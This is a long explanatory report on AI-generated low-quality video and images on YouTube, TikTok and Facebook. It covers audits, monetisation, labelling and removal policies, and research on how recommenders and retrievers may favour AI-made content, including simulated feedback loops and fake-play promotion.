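Children also make it harder to tell what a viewer chose from what YouTube recommended. Allison Sims, a mother who spoke to the Times, played her two-year-old nursery rhymes on her own YouTube account, and the child worked out how to scroll through Shorts. The account recorded the child's viewing as the mother's. A two-year-old who leaves a clip running because the colours are bright gives the recommender the same signal as an adult who enjoyed it.

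The Star reports that the Times sent YouTube five channels as examples. YouTube suspended all five from its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue, and barred them from YouTube Kids. It also removed three realistic AI videos from YouTube Kids. In April 2026 more than 200 organisations and experts wrote to the heads of YouTube and Google about AI videos for children. Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026) reports that the children's advocacy group Fairplay organised the letter and that the American Federation of Teachers signed it.

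### TikTok

Kapwing later ran a similar test on TikTok and found that 59% of the first 500 videos were AI slop, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. The article describes this as three times YouTube's rate, but Kapwing tested YouTube in October 2025 and TikTok in 2026. AI video spread quickly between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference. Kapwing also analysed 10,742 TikTok videos in 20 popular categories and found the highest share of AI slop in children's content, at 57%.

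The European research group AI Forensics looked for the producers instead. Its *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* identified 354 TikTok accounts that automate production and post rapidly to test what the recommender will promote. They had published over 43,000 mostly AI-made posts with 4.5 billion views, an average of about 105,000 a post. The average probably reflects a few very popular posts and a great many that failed. TikTok had labelled less than 1.38% of this content as AI-generated, and 55% of the AI content had no label from anyone.

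An earlier study by the same group, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), found that 58% of AI content on TikTok was unlabelled in one round of data collection and 41% in a second. Creators had added all but one of the labels themselves. Only 17% of videos that mixed AI images with ordinary footage carried a label, compared with 53% of videos made entirely from AI images. The study found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos. This suggests that labelling a video does little to reduce engagement, although creators who choose to label their videos may differ from those who don't.

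### From script to advertising revenue

*AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, describes a network of 26 channels that publish political videos in English and Russian. A language model writes the script, and other software supplies a synthetic host and the narration. The operator then adds a sensational title and thumbnail and uploads the video. Several channels appeared in waves in the spring and summer of 2025. Eight stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together, which suggests that one operator ran at least those eight.

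Running several channels protects the operator, since YouTube may close one and leave the others running, and gives each topic more chances to succeed. If a video costs $3 to make and earns its creator $1 per thousand views after YouTube's share, it breaks even at 3,000 views. At that rate, the network's two billion views would have earned about $2 million if YouTube had run advertisements on all of them. For any Shorts among them, part of that money would have come out of other creators' shares of the pool. DFRLab's view totals are weaker evidence about the recommender than the tests with new accounts, because the totals do not separate recommendations from searches, and people do search for war news.

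Most producers work on a smaller scale. Brookings (2026) discusses YouTube tutorials that teach people to make "faceless" children's videos, in which the maker never appears. The tutorials advise producing them at scale, since "something will trend". Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan, told the Times that making AI videos for children had become her full-time job. She said their visual effects followed a model that children's television had used for years. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025) profiles Mark Lawrence Garilao, who was making one or two AI clips a day about an adventurous kitten.

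The methods of making AI videos keep changing. Zou and Xu describe explainer videos that spread in autumn 2026, made by having a language model write a program that draws every frame. No video generator is used, so a detector trained on the traces that video generators leave would find none in these videos.

### Why watch time rewards these videos

None of this requires fake views. A recommender that aims for watch time can favour a cheap clip because real people keep watching it. A simplified score for a Short is

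expected watch time = share of viewers who don't swipe away × average seconds they watch

Suppose a person spends two days making a 60-second science video. When it appears in people's feeds, 40% stay and watch for an average of 45 seconds, so the average viewing time per showing is 18 seconds. A 12-second AI clip of a monkey stealing a cake keeps 80% of viewers. Shorts repeat automatically, and those who stay watch the clip twice on average while they work out what happened, so its average is 19 seconds. The clip scores slightly higher on this measure, though hardly anyone would have searched for it.

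If the recommender uses the percentage of a video that people watch, the clip's lead is much larger, at 200% against 75%. YouTube doesn't publish how it weights these signals or treats replays, so this example shows only a possible mechanism. As with cheap songs, an uploader can post 50 variations of the monkey clip and make more like the ones that get views.

Videos that do well early then tend to gain more viewers. Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, classified 685,842 Shorts while varying how long their test viewers watched. Recommendations that began with politically sensitive subjects drifted towards entertainment and towards joyful or neutral videos, and the system disproportionately promoted videos that already had many views and likes. The researchers classified videos by topic and tone, but not by whether AI had made them. However,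 this drift favours short, cheerful clips without politics, which are among the easiest videos to generate with AI.

### Payment rules and labels

YouTube has responded mostly through its rules on who gets paid. On 15 July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" rule the "inauthentic content" rule and clarified that it covered mass-produced videos. In July 2026 it rewrote the guidance around three categories that cannot earn advertising revenue: generic or repetitive content; "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, such as a series about animals in exaggerated peril; and AI personas that pose as experts on health, law, finance or politics. Tubefilter stresses that the 2026 changes were a clarification and added no new reasons for removing payment. YouTube said the same about the 2025 wording.

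YouTube's disclosure rule is separate from its payment policy, and the two treat the same video differently. The disclosure rule requires creators to declare realistic altered or synthetic content, meaning anything a viewer could mistake for a real person, place or event.

| Video | Must the creator disclose AI? | Can it earn advertising revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI footage of an invented disaster, presented as real | Yes | No |
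| AI-generated "doctor" who looks real and gives health advice | Yes | No |
| Cartoon AI animals singing the alphabet | No | Yes, unless the channel is repetitive or low-quality |
| Researched script with a cartoon background made by AI | No | Yes |

Many of the videos that small children see are in the third row, so creators can leave them unlabelled without breaking any rule. Fortune (2026) reported in April that YouTube was developing AI labels for YouTube Kids but had given no date. The Times also found that creators did not consistently declare realistic videos that need a label. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found that only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation in its sample, across all the platforms it studied, was visibly marked as synthetic.

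The payment rules also have limited reach. Reviewers can't watch every video, so they may concentrate on a channel's most viewed and newest ones. A channel that loses advertising revenue can stay on YouTube, and some channels have other income. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel in Kapwing's list with 2.02 billion views, appeared to have an affiliate link to the online shop Coupang. Such a link would still earn it a commission on viewers' purchases.

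### Removals and what followed

In his letter for 2026, dated 21 January by Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026), Mohan promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI video by building on YouTube's existing systems against spam and clickbait. He also wrote that the company had learned not to impose preconceived ideas on creators, since formats that once looked odd, such as watching other people play video games, had become mainstream.

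Later that month Kapwing checked its list of the 100 AI slop channels with the most subscribers. Net Influencer reports that 16 were gone, 11 of them deleted and five emptied of videos. Together they had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, about 7% of the views Kapwing had counted across all 278 channels. Tubefilter (2026) put the number of missing channels at 18 or more and reported that AI slop was still prevalent on YouTube. According to IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?*, YouTube's reason was that the channels had breached its spam policy.

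Kapwing's follow-up checked only whether channels still existed. No one appears to have published a repeat of the 500-video test on YouTube, so the effect of the changes on what new accounts are recommended is unknown. Repeating the test properly would mean opening perhaps 50 accounts in several countries, following a fixed script for how long to watch, and comparing the results with the October 2025 baseline. Even a large fall in the share of AI videos would be hard to interpret, because that baseline came from one account.

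Google may be removing far more channels than these lists suggest. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a system that closed 130,000 channels in 50,000 linked groups over six months. The system looks for related accounts and patterns of synthetic spam instead of judging videos one at a time, so it can catch a network even if every video is slightly different. The paper refers only to a "major" online video platform, and Outlook Respawn notes that Google has not confirmed that it is YouTube. The same article also notes a risk to legitimate businesses that run several channels. Spam channels often have few viewers, so the number of channels closed is a poor guide to the effect on viewers.

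The removals that the public can check have tended to follow outside reports. YouTube acted against the five channels after the Times sent them in. *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (Tani and Massara, 2026) says that in September 2026 the company did the same with accounts that the news site Semafor had named earlier that week. This may simply be because journalists can see only the cases they raised.

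Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that by June 2026 YouTube was also testing surveys that ask viewers to identify AI slop. Surveys can reveal that people sometimes regret a clip they watched to the end, which watch time misses. But viewers can't reliably identify AI videos, and human creators who never show their faces told Constantin that the crackdown was penalising them too. History videos that a person narrates over still pictures, for example, can look much like an AI channel's.

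### YouTube's own AI tools

YouTube also supplies tools for making AI video. Mohan's letter says that more than a million channels a day used its AI creation tools in December 2025. If each had posted one video made with them, those videos would have made up about 5% of daily uploads, although some channels may have used the tools without posting anything. YouTube's *Creator updates* lists a feature from that month, "Make me move", that uses AI to animate a photo for a Short. Mohan also promised that in 2026 creators would be able to make Shorts using their own likeness.

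YouTube labels videos made with its own tools, so it knows more about them than about uploads from other generators. It also has a commercial reason to separate good AI video from bad, whereas Deezer excludes all fully AI-generated music. Mohan told Wired that a video that is 75% AI-generated is no better or worse than one that is 5%, as long as a human made it. A detector can estimate those percentages, but the payment rules depend on whether a video has a creator's "original, authentic insights", which a reviewer has to judge.

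## Facebook: unlabelled AI images sent to people who did not follow the page

AI-generated pictures were spreading through Facebook's main feed about two years before Kapwing opened its test account on YouTube. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) examined 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 such pictures. A Page is a public profile for a business, a band or a publication. They found that Facebook sometimes showed the pictures to people who followed none of these Pages, and that many viewers seemed to take them for photographs.

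### Finding the images

The researchers noticed that Pages with no obvious connection to each other used the same captions. "Made it with my own hands" appeared under pictures of people beside woodcarvings, and "No one ever blessed me" under pictures of old people, amputees and infants. They found more Pages by searching for these phrases in CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts. Others came from Facebook groups whose members hunt for AI images, and from the researchers' own feeds. They did not use an AI detector.

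DiResta and Goldstein then judged the pictures by eye. On one Page they found a statue with three hands and another whose hands melted together. They also looked for sets of similar images, because a Page would often post a few dozen snow carvings that all looked alike, then a few dozen watermelon carvings. They acknowledge that this method catches careless operators but misses anyone who deletes the botched images. The Pages they studied also had mostly English captions.

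In April 2024 the median Page had 81,000 followers. Houses and cabins were a theme on 43 Pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13. One picture of Jesus as a crab, with smaller crabs worshipping him, got 209,000 reactions.

The most successful picture showed a kitchen with slightly deformed stove knobs and cabinet handles. It came from a former cooking Page called Cafehailee, and its 40 million views put it among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts for the third quarter of 2023. Facebook counts a view whenever a post appears in someone's feed, so many of those views may have come from people who scrolled past.

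Even 40 million views is a tiny share of the feed. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) lists the top 20 posts in the United States for the second quarter of 2026. Together they reached about 569 million viewers and made up about 0.03% of all views, which implies roughly two trillion views that quarter. If the feed was about that size in 2023, the kitchen picture accounted for 0.002% of it. The study found hundreds of millions of exposures to AI images in total, which shows that such pictures could go viral but not how common they were.

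### How the pictures reached strangers

Facebook used to fill its feed mainly with posts from friends, groups and Pages that a person had chosen to follow. It has since added many more "unconnected posts", which are suggestions from sources the person doesn't follow. DiResta and Goldstein cite a 2022 report in The Verge on an internal memo that planned this change, which the company thought it needed to compete with TikTok.

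| Period | Unconnected posts as a share of US feed views |
|---|---|
| April–June 2021 | 8% |
| July–September 2023 | 24% |
| January–March 2026 | 39.0% |
| April–June 2026 | 36.6% |

Meta's log of changes to the *Widely Viewed Content Report* lists no change to how Meta calculates this share, so the figures should be comparable. Friends' posts made up 20.2% of views in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) reported that 57% of the posts people saw came from family and friends, though that category may have been broader.

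The direct evidence that Facebook suggested AI images comes from a few people's feeds. DiResta and Goldstein began to see more of them after clicking on some for their research, although they followed none of the Pages that posted them. After searches that returned AI-generated homes or furniture, Facebook suggested AI images on unrelated subjects. Two colleagues had seen such images before they began researching them, and Reddit users were complaining about them. These observations can't establish how often Facebook suggested AI images, which an audit using new accounts would measure.

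The engagement figures also suggest that the pictures spread well beyond the Pages' followers. Four of the most popular got between 805,000 and 1.4 million reactions each, about 10 to 17 times the median Page's following. But posts can also reach strangers when friends share them, and outside researchers can't see how many views come from sharing and how many from recommendation. DiResta and Goldstein say only that they "suspect" the recommender was partly responsible.

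Follower counts are a poor guide to how many real people chose to follow a Page. Fifty of the 125 Pages had changed their names, and some had gained huge numbers of followers before posting anything that would explain the growth. A touring band's Page, Rock the Nation USA, had about 9,400 followers when it became "Life Nature" on 29 December 2023. It gained nearly 329,000 more in the week starting 31 December. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked it. Other Pages the operators took over had belonged to a church in Georgia, a windmill seller and a high school band.

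### What the operators earned

Many of the Pages made money outside Facebook. Spam Pages put a link to a website full of advertisements in the first comment under a picture. Scam Pages offered products that didn't exist or asked people for personal details. Some older Pages had mostly posted links before switching to pictures, possibly because their operators thought the recommender preferred pictures. Posts with links drew just under 13% of feed views in 2021 and 1.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Among unconnected posts, about one view in 200 was of a post with a link.

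404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* found that Facebook was also directly paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for AI images through its performance bonus. These creators learned the method from YouTube videos and from guides sold on Telegram. In one video, the presenter Gyan Abhishek points to a picture of an emaciated old man covered in insects and tells his Hindi-speaking viewers to set up a similar Page. He also recommends a Page of houses shaped like animals because most of its traffic comes from the United States, where advertisers pay more for each view.

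Abhishek says that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes. This is not a published rate, and he contradicts it when he says that a picture with 700 likes must have earned $100. At $100 for 1,000 likes, the crab Jesus picture would have earned nearly $21,000, which is hard to believe. People who teach others how to make money this way also have a reason to exaggerate.

Much smaller sums would still be worth pursuing in some places. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* says payouts that look marginal by American standards go further in countries such as India, Pakistan and Indonesia. Gizmodo, summarising the investigation, says people post dozens of images a day and make a living from the engagement. If, for illustration, someone makes 30 images a day at two minutes each, and one in a hundred earns $10 while the rest earn nothing, they earn $90 a month for 30 hours of work, or $3 an hour. That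 is less than half the US federal minimum wage, but almost five times the going rate where an eight-hour day's labour pays $5.

If Meta funded the bonuses itself, they did not take money from a shared pool, as AI songs do. The losses were clearer for the bands and churches whose Pages were stolen and for people who tried to buy things that did not exist. Other creators lost space in the feed.

Meta's reply to the investigation began, "We encourage creators to use AI tools to produce high-quality content", according to Sherwood News.

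### What the comments reveal

DiResta and Goldstein inferred from the comments that many users were fooled. For example, people congratulated a child on a painting, though both were AI-generated. Posts captioned "This is my first cake! I will be glad for your marks" drew more than a million interactions in about three months. Other users noticed, and some posted "scam alert" graphics under the pictures. A reviewer described Love Baby, a Page that had apparently belonged to a shop in Maryland, as "mostly Fake/AI".

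The researchers did not count how many comments took the pictures as real, and most comments gave no indication either way. Such a count would be hard to interpret. Someone who praises a carved horse may believe a person carved it, simply like the picture, or be politely answering a request for praise in the caption. The crab Jesus image got roughly 50 reactions for every comment, and far more people presumably scrolled past without reacting or commenting.

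The study found apparently fake accounts among the commenters. They used stolen profile photos, flipped left to right, and replied to other commenters with offers to sell them things. Meta (2026) estimates in a report for the European Union that fake accounts were about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Their share of comments could be much higher. If 5% of accounts are fake and each comments 20 times as often as a real one, fake accounts write just over half of all comments.

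This bias in the comments probably makes the audience look more gullible than it is. Operators of fake accounts have no reason to warn anyone that a picture is AI-generated, and a Page's owner can delete warnings from real users. Showing the pictures to a random sample of Facebook users and asking what they see would give a much better estimate of how many people are fooled.

### Rules against copying, and labels

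In July 2025 Meta announced that it would reduce the reach of accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's posts, and suspend their payments. Meta's *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025) defines unoriginal content as content that repeatedly reuses another creator's work without credit. This definition does not appear to cover a newly generated image, which is not a copy of anyone's post. Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) updated the guidelines in March to specify that copied posts themselves lose reach, but did not mention AI. Tubefilter noted that Facebook does not specifically class AI-generated content as spammy or low-quality. Meta reported that views of original Reels, its short videos, roughly doubled in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Since a generated Reel can apparently count as original, the increase may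 include AI videos.

Meta began labelling AI content in May 2024. It adds an "AI info" label when an uploader declares that a post is AI-generated or when the file carries a standard signal from the software that made it. A post can go unlabelled if the uploader doesn't declare it and the tool leaves no signal. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024 the label appeared on more than 360 million items on Facebook and was displayed more than 380 billion times. Users clicked on it or took some other action about once in every 14,600 displays. Meta gave no total for all content, so the share of viewing that went to labelled posts is unknown.

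Until December 2026, Meta did not require a label on the pictures in DiResta and Goldstein's study. It required one for realistic video and audio, but specified on its help page that the requirement "does not apply to images". Meta could still label images it detected as AI-generated.

Video was not always labelled either. In 2026 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a deceptive AI video with more than 700,000 views. According to *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* (Oversight Board, 2026), several commenters had said the video was AI-generated and six users had reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed the reports. Meta told the Board that the video needed no label, but the Board said it should have carried a "High risk AI" label. The Page had been eligible for Stars, which let viewers tip creators. Meta removed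 the Page only after the Board asked about the accounts behind it.

On 2 December 2026 Meta extended the requirement to photorealistic images and tied it to recommendations. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, reports that Facebook will stop recommending realistic AI posts that it detects without a label, and will restrict the whole Page if its owner repeatedly fails to label them. The uploader can make a post eligible for recommendation again by labelling it or winning a review. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) adds that a restricted post may reach only existing followers, and that adding a label does not reduce reach. The table applies both sets of rules to posts like those in the 2024 study.

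| Post | Rules against copying | Label rule of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New AI kitchen, no label | Apparently original | Not recommended, if Meta detects it |
| New AI kitchen, labelled | Apparently original | Can be recommended |
| AI kitchen copied from another Page, labelled | Reach reduced, with penalties for the whole Page if it keeps doing this | No further limit |
| Jesus as a crab, no label | Apparently original | Probably can be recommended, since nobody would mistake it for a photograph |

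An operator who complies may lose very little engagement, since AI Forensics found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok. Those who don't comply will depend on Meta missing their posts. Instagram, which adopted the same rule, admits that its automated systems can't identify every AI-generated post (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that enforcement will work and describes fake veterans and faith healers still circulating on Meta's platforms. Meta's quarterly lists of top posts don't identify which posts are AI-generated, so in their present form they won't show whether enforcement is working.

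### Meta's own AI content

Meta can't exclude AI-generated pictures and video from its recommendations without hurting a product of its own, whereas Deezer can exclude all fully AI-generated music. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app, and let users post these videos to Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *2026* (2026), a review of how AI was helping its business, reports that the number of people generating media in Meta AI each day tripled in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. It also reports that Facebook was showing over 25% more Reels on the day they were posted than in the previous quarter, which would benefit anyone who can produce new videos quickly.

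A rule based on disclosure avoids most of this conflict. Meta may automatically add the required label to posts made with its own tools, while people who use another company's generator may have to add it by hand. The tools are also valuable to Meta's advertising business. The company put the combined revenue run-rate of its video generation tools for advertisers at $10 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

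## Experiments on feedback loops between recommenders and AI content

Meta's figures cannot show whether Facebook's recommender favoured an AI-generated kitchen over a photograph of a real one, or only responded to the reactions that either image would have got. To separate these explanations, researchers give a ranking model a human-made item and a machine-made copy with the same meaning, and check which it ranks higher. A consistent preference for the copies is called source bias. To test whether the bias grows, researchers simulate people choosing from the ranked lists and retrain the model on those choices.

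### Source bias in search engines

The early experiments were on search. A neural retriever, the part of a search engine that finds documents for a query, turns the query and each document into lists of numbers. It scores a document by multiplying its numbers by the query's and adding the results, much as a recommender does with users and items. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had the language model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages. Each rewrite should mean the same as its original and so answer the same queries.

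When Dai and colleagues searched the human and rewritten collections separately, the results were similar. The retriever ANCE put a correct abstract first for 38.7% of queries in the human collection and 41.0% in the rewritten one. Mixing the collections produced a much larger gap. Xion and Nejdl (2026) repeated this test in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* and found that ANCE put a correct rewrite first for 24.7% of queries and a correct original for 15.3%. Dai and colleagues found an even stronger bias in re-rankers, the models that refine a retriever's list.

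Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, extended the test to images. They generated several images for each photograph in two standard collections and kept the one most similar to it. Five people judged whether the photograph or the AI image fitted the caption better. For one collection, they chose the photograph in 46% of cases and the AI image in 14%, and rated the rest equal. The retrieval models nevertheless tended to rank the AI images higher, and adding AI images to their training data increased this bias. Xion and Nejdl cite a similar result by Gao and colleagues for video.

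None of these experiments used music. They also treat any difference in ranking between a copy and its original as bias, because both have the same relevance label. But if a rewrite is clearer than the original, ranking it higher might help readers. The picture test is stronger evidence of bias, since its judges mostly did not think the AI images were better.

### Where the bias comes from

An early explanation for why neural retrievers favor AI text was perplexity, which measures how hard it is for a language model to predict a text word by word. AI text has low perplexity because it consists of likely words. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that neural retrievers overrate low-perplexity text, based partly on rewrites generated with different degrees of randomness.

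Two papers from 2026 trace the bias to training instead. Xion and Nejdl tested retrievers before and after the usual training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages marked as relevant. Before this training, a retriever called Contriever ranked a correct human abstract first for 27.7% of queries and a correct AI rewrite first for 22.7%. Afterwards, it ranked the human abstract first for 24.0% and the rewrite first for 31.0%. In other retrievers without this training, the preference reversed between the abstracts and Wikipedia. Training on AI-written text produced a strong preference for AI text.

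Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained on relevance labels ranked AI text higher in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, though not always by a statistically significant margin. In these combinations, the AI share of the top five places, with higher places counting for more, ranged from 50.5% to 67%, where 50% would mean an equal split with human text. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results. One of them, SimCSE, ranked human text higher on 13 collections, but after training on MS MARCO it ranked AI text higher on 13 and tied on the other.

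Huang and colleagues suggest that retrievers learn a shortcut from the relevance labels. Passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest, so a model learns to favor fluent text, and AI text is fluent. The AI passages were often shorter, but the preference for them remained when the researchers made them longer. Perplexity alone does not capture the shortcut well, however. Its correlation with the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in absolute value, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation, and Xion and Nejdl found that a retriever's own perplexity estimates agreed with relevance little better than chance.

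Source bias therefore exists in the most common kind of neural search model, but it isn't a property of neural ranking in general. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword search, which many large systems still use because it takes little compute, also doesn't consistently favour human or AI text. Removing the bias may make rankings worse, since *Cocktail* (2024), the benchmark that supplied Huang and colleagues' test collections, found in over 1,000 experiments that models which ranked better also tended to be more biased.

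A recommender can have source bias only if it uses an item's content. One that learns entirely from plays has data on who listened to a song but not on its style. Content matters most for new items with no plays, so source bias would act mainly when the platform decides which uploads to give more exposure.

### A simulated loop, step by step

*Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) extended the study of source bias from search to recommendation. It used Amazon reviews of health, beauty and sports products, with between 11,000 and 18,000 customers in each category. Four recommenders predicted which product a customer would review next, using only the written descriptions. ChatGPT and three other language models rewrote the descriptions, so every product appeared once with its original text and once with an AI version. Because only the descriptions were AI-written,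 the experiment addresses a narrower question than how recommenders treat AI-made books or songs.

At first the AI copies appeared only among the candidates. The researchers scored each version from 0 to 100, with higher scores for versions the recommender ranked nearer the top. They used two language models to read the descriptions, which gave 24 combinations of recommender and product category. The ChatGPT copies scored higher than the originals in 21 of them. In health products, for example, the copies scored 47.6 and the originals 32.7 with the recommender SASRec.

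They then replaced the descriptions in each customer's history with AI ones, a tenth at a time until all were replaced, without retraining the recommenders. The more AI text a history contained, the higher the recommenders ranked AI copies. On a platform, the bias would therefore grow even between retraining rounds, as customers bought products with AI descriptions.

The last step closed the loop. Simulated customers chose from the mixed lists, and the chance that a customer looked at the item in place k was

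P(looked at) = k^(−η)

With η = 1, the second item gets half as much attention as the first. The main test set η to infinity, so customers looked only at the top item. Their choices became the next round's training data, and the share of AI items among those choices set their share in the histories. The gap grew each round and then levelled off. In health products, the uncorrected recommenders' scores for AI copies reached about three and a half to four times those for originals. In beauty products, even recommenders that had not favoured the copies at first came to do so.

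With an infinite η, an item with a slight lead in the ranking gets all of the attention, which is about the harshest setting possible. The bias also grew under three other models of clicking, two of them neural networks. But the customers in the main test chose by position and could not react against AI text as such, so the test could not show how the loop would weaken if real people did.

Every recommender also became less accurate at its original task in every category, losing between 3 and 16 points out of 100 from the first round to the twentieth. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the AI items. The simulated choices may also have contributed, since a recommender trained on clicks determined by its own rankings gets little information about what people want. Running the same loop with only human-written descriptions would help separate the causes.

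AI-written reviews seem to carry less information than human ones. In *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026) had a language model write hotel reviews to match TripAdvisor users' ratings, then trained recommenders on either these or human reviews. The recommenders trained on human reviews predicted ratings best and still worked well on AI reviews. Those trained on AI reviews did worse on both kinds, though better than recommenders with no reviews. Asking the language model for an encouraging, constructive or critical tone narrowed the gap.

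Zhou and colleagues also found a way to stop the growth. They had a language model rewrite every description in the training data, and penalised the recommender for scoring a text and its rewrite differently. For health products, with copies from several language models, the AI scores fell from about four times the human scores to within 14% of them. Accuracy changed by −1.7 to +4.3 points across all the tests. The method doesn't require knowing which descriptions AI wrote. An earlier correction had gone too far, and human text dominated.

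### A worked example

A small calculation shows what decides whether a slight advantage grows. Suppose a service has 1,000 human-made and 1,000 synthetic items and makes 100,000 recommendations in each round, or 50 per item on average. It ranks items by their plays in the previous round, and its ranking model gives synthetic items a 10% advantage on top:

exposure ratio = 1.1 × play ratio in the previous round

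Synthetic and human items start equal, so in round 1 synthetic items get 1.1 times as much exposure as human ones, or 52.4% of the total. If people play whatever the service recommends, synthetic items also get 1.1 times as many plays, and in round 2 they get 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as much exposure. By round 3 they get 1.33 times as much. The average synthetic item is then recommended 57 times for every 43 times the average human one is, although listeners like them equally.

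The table gives the synthetic items' share of recommendations under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | If it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% advantage in every round | 52.4% | 54.8% | 57.1% | Approaches 100% |
| 10% advantage in round 1 only | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% | Stays there |
| 10% advantage, and popular items get more than their share | 52.4% | 55.9% | 61.1% | Approaches 100% sooner |
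| 10% advantage, but people play synthetic items 15% less often | 52.4% | 50.7% | 49.0% | Approaches 0% |
| 10% advantage, with a fifth of recommendations chosen at random | 51.9% | 53.4% | 54.6% | Levels off at 59% |
| No advantage, but bots add 5% more plays, all of synthetic items | 50.0% | 52.4% | 54.6% | Approaches 100% |

The growth comes from applying the advantage again in every round. If the advantage affects only new items, because the service later relies on plays, the synthetic items keep their early lead but don't extend it. The calculation for the third row raises the play ratio to the power of 1.5.

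The synthetic share stops growing once people's dislike of synthetic items outweighs the advantage. With a 10% advantage, that happens when people play synthetic items about 9% less often. If they played them only 5% less often, the synthetic share would still rise, at first by about one percentage point a round. The real figures are unknown, but in late 2025 AI tracks made up a much smaller share of Spotify's recommendation network than of its catalogue, which fits low engagement outweighing the advantage better than it fits the advantage compounding.

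Random exploration caps synthetic items' share of recommendations without anyone having to judge the items, as long as there are about as many synthetic items as human-made ones. If uploaders added 8,000 more synthetic items, nine in ten random recommendations would go to synthetic items, and exploration would help them. Volume also mattered in *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (2024), a simulation of humans and AI accounts sharing content. AI accounts got a larger share of views when they posted more often than humans, changed their content faster or started with more influence.

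### Fake plays as training data

The table's last row involves no source bias. Bots inflate the play counts of synthetic items, the ranking model treats those plays as demand, and real people start to see the items. We can't tell from Michael Smith's case how often this happens, because he spread his fake plays thinly across many songs.

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulates a group of coordinated accounts trying to promote target items through a recommender. Its main tests have 200 agents and 1,000 items, 40 of which are targets. The recommender shows each agent ten items in each of 30 rounds. The researchers run every test with and without the coordinated activity and measure how much it raises the targets' share of other users' recommendations. The targets don't have to be AI-made, so the results apply equally to human-made songs with bot plays.

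When the recommender chose items at random, the fake activity made practically no difference. A recommender that ranked by popularity raised the targets' exposure by 47 percentage points on data from the music site LastFM and by 14 points on MovieLens, a set of film ratings. One that combined popularity with each user's tastes raised it by 39 and 16 points. In the LastFM test, the coordinated accounts made 1,120 fake interactions. If all 200 agents had been ordinary users, the targets would have gained about 28,000 recommendations, or 25 for each fake interaction. The true number is somewhat lower because some agents were coordinated accounts.

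But this simulated service is tiny, so 1,120 fake interactions make up a large part of its training data. A second test used LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of users and the items they have interacted with, and retrained it on data that included fake profiles. The researchers promoted nine films, one at a time, at six levels of fake activity. Up to 15% fake profiles, the promotion had essentially no effect. The gain was at most 0.2 percentage points at 20%, and it jumped to about 3.5 at 25%. If the lists again had ten places, roughly one in three contained the promoted film at the 25% level. Raising the level to 30% added nothing.

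If the percentage refers to real users, it would take about 2.5 million fake accounts to reach the 25% threshold on a service with 10 million real users, and Smith had at most 10,000. The threshold could be easier to reach in a small country or an obscure genre, where the recommender has few real listeners to learn from. Li and colleagues warn against treating it as universal because they tested only one strategy and one retraining schedule.

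The fake profiles worked only if they also interacted with ordinary popular films, and had almost no effect at any level if they interacted only with the target film. The reason is unclear from this test, because some of the promoted films already had real viewers, so even the target-only profiles were not necessarily cut off from real users. The result is consistent with the idea that Smith's bots, which played only his catalogue, mostly gave the recommenders information about each other. Hacked accounts are probably more dangerous, because they mix fake plays with the owner's real listening, which could link a fraudster's track to other people with similar tastes.

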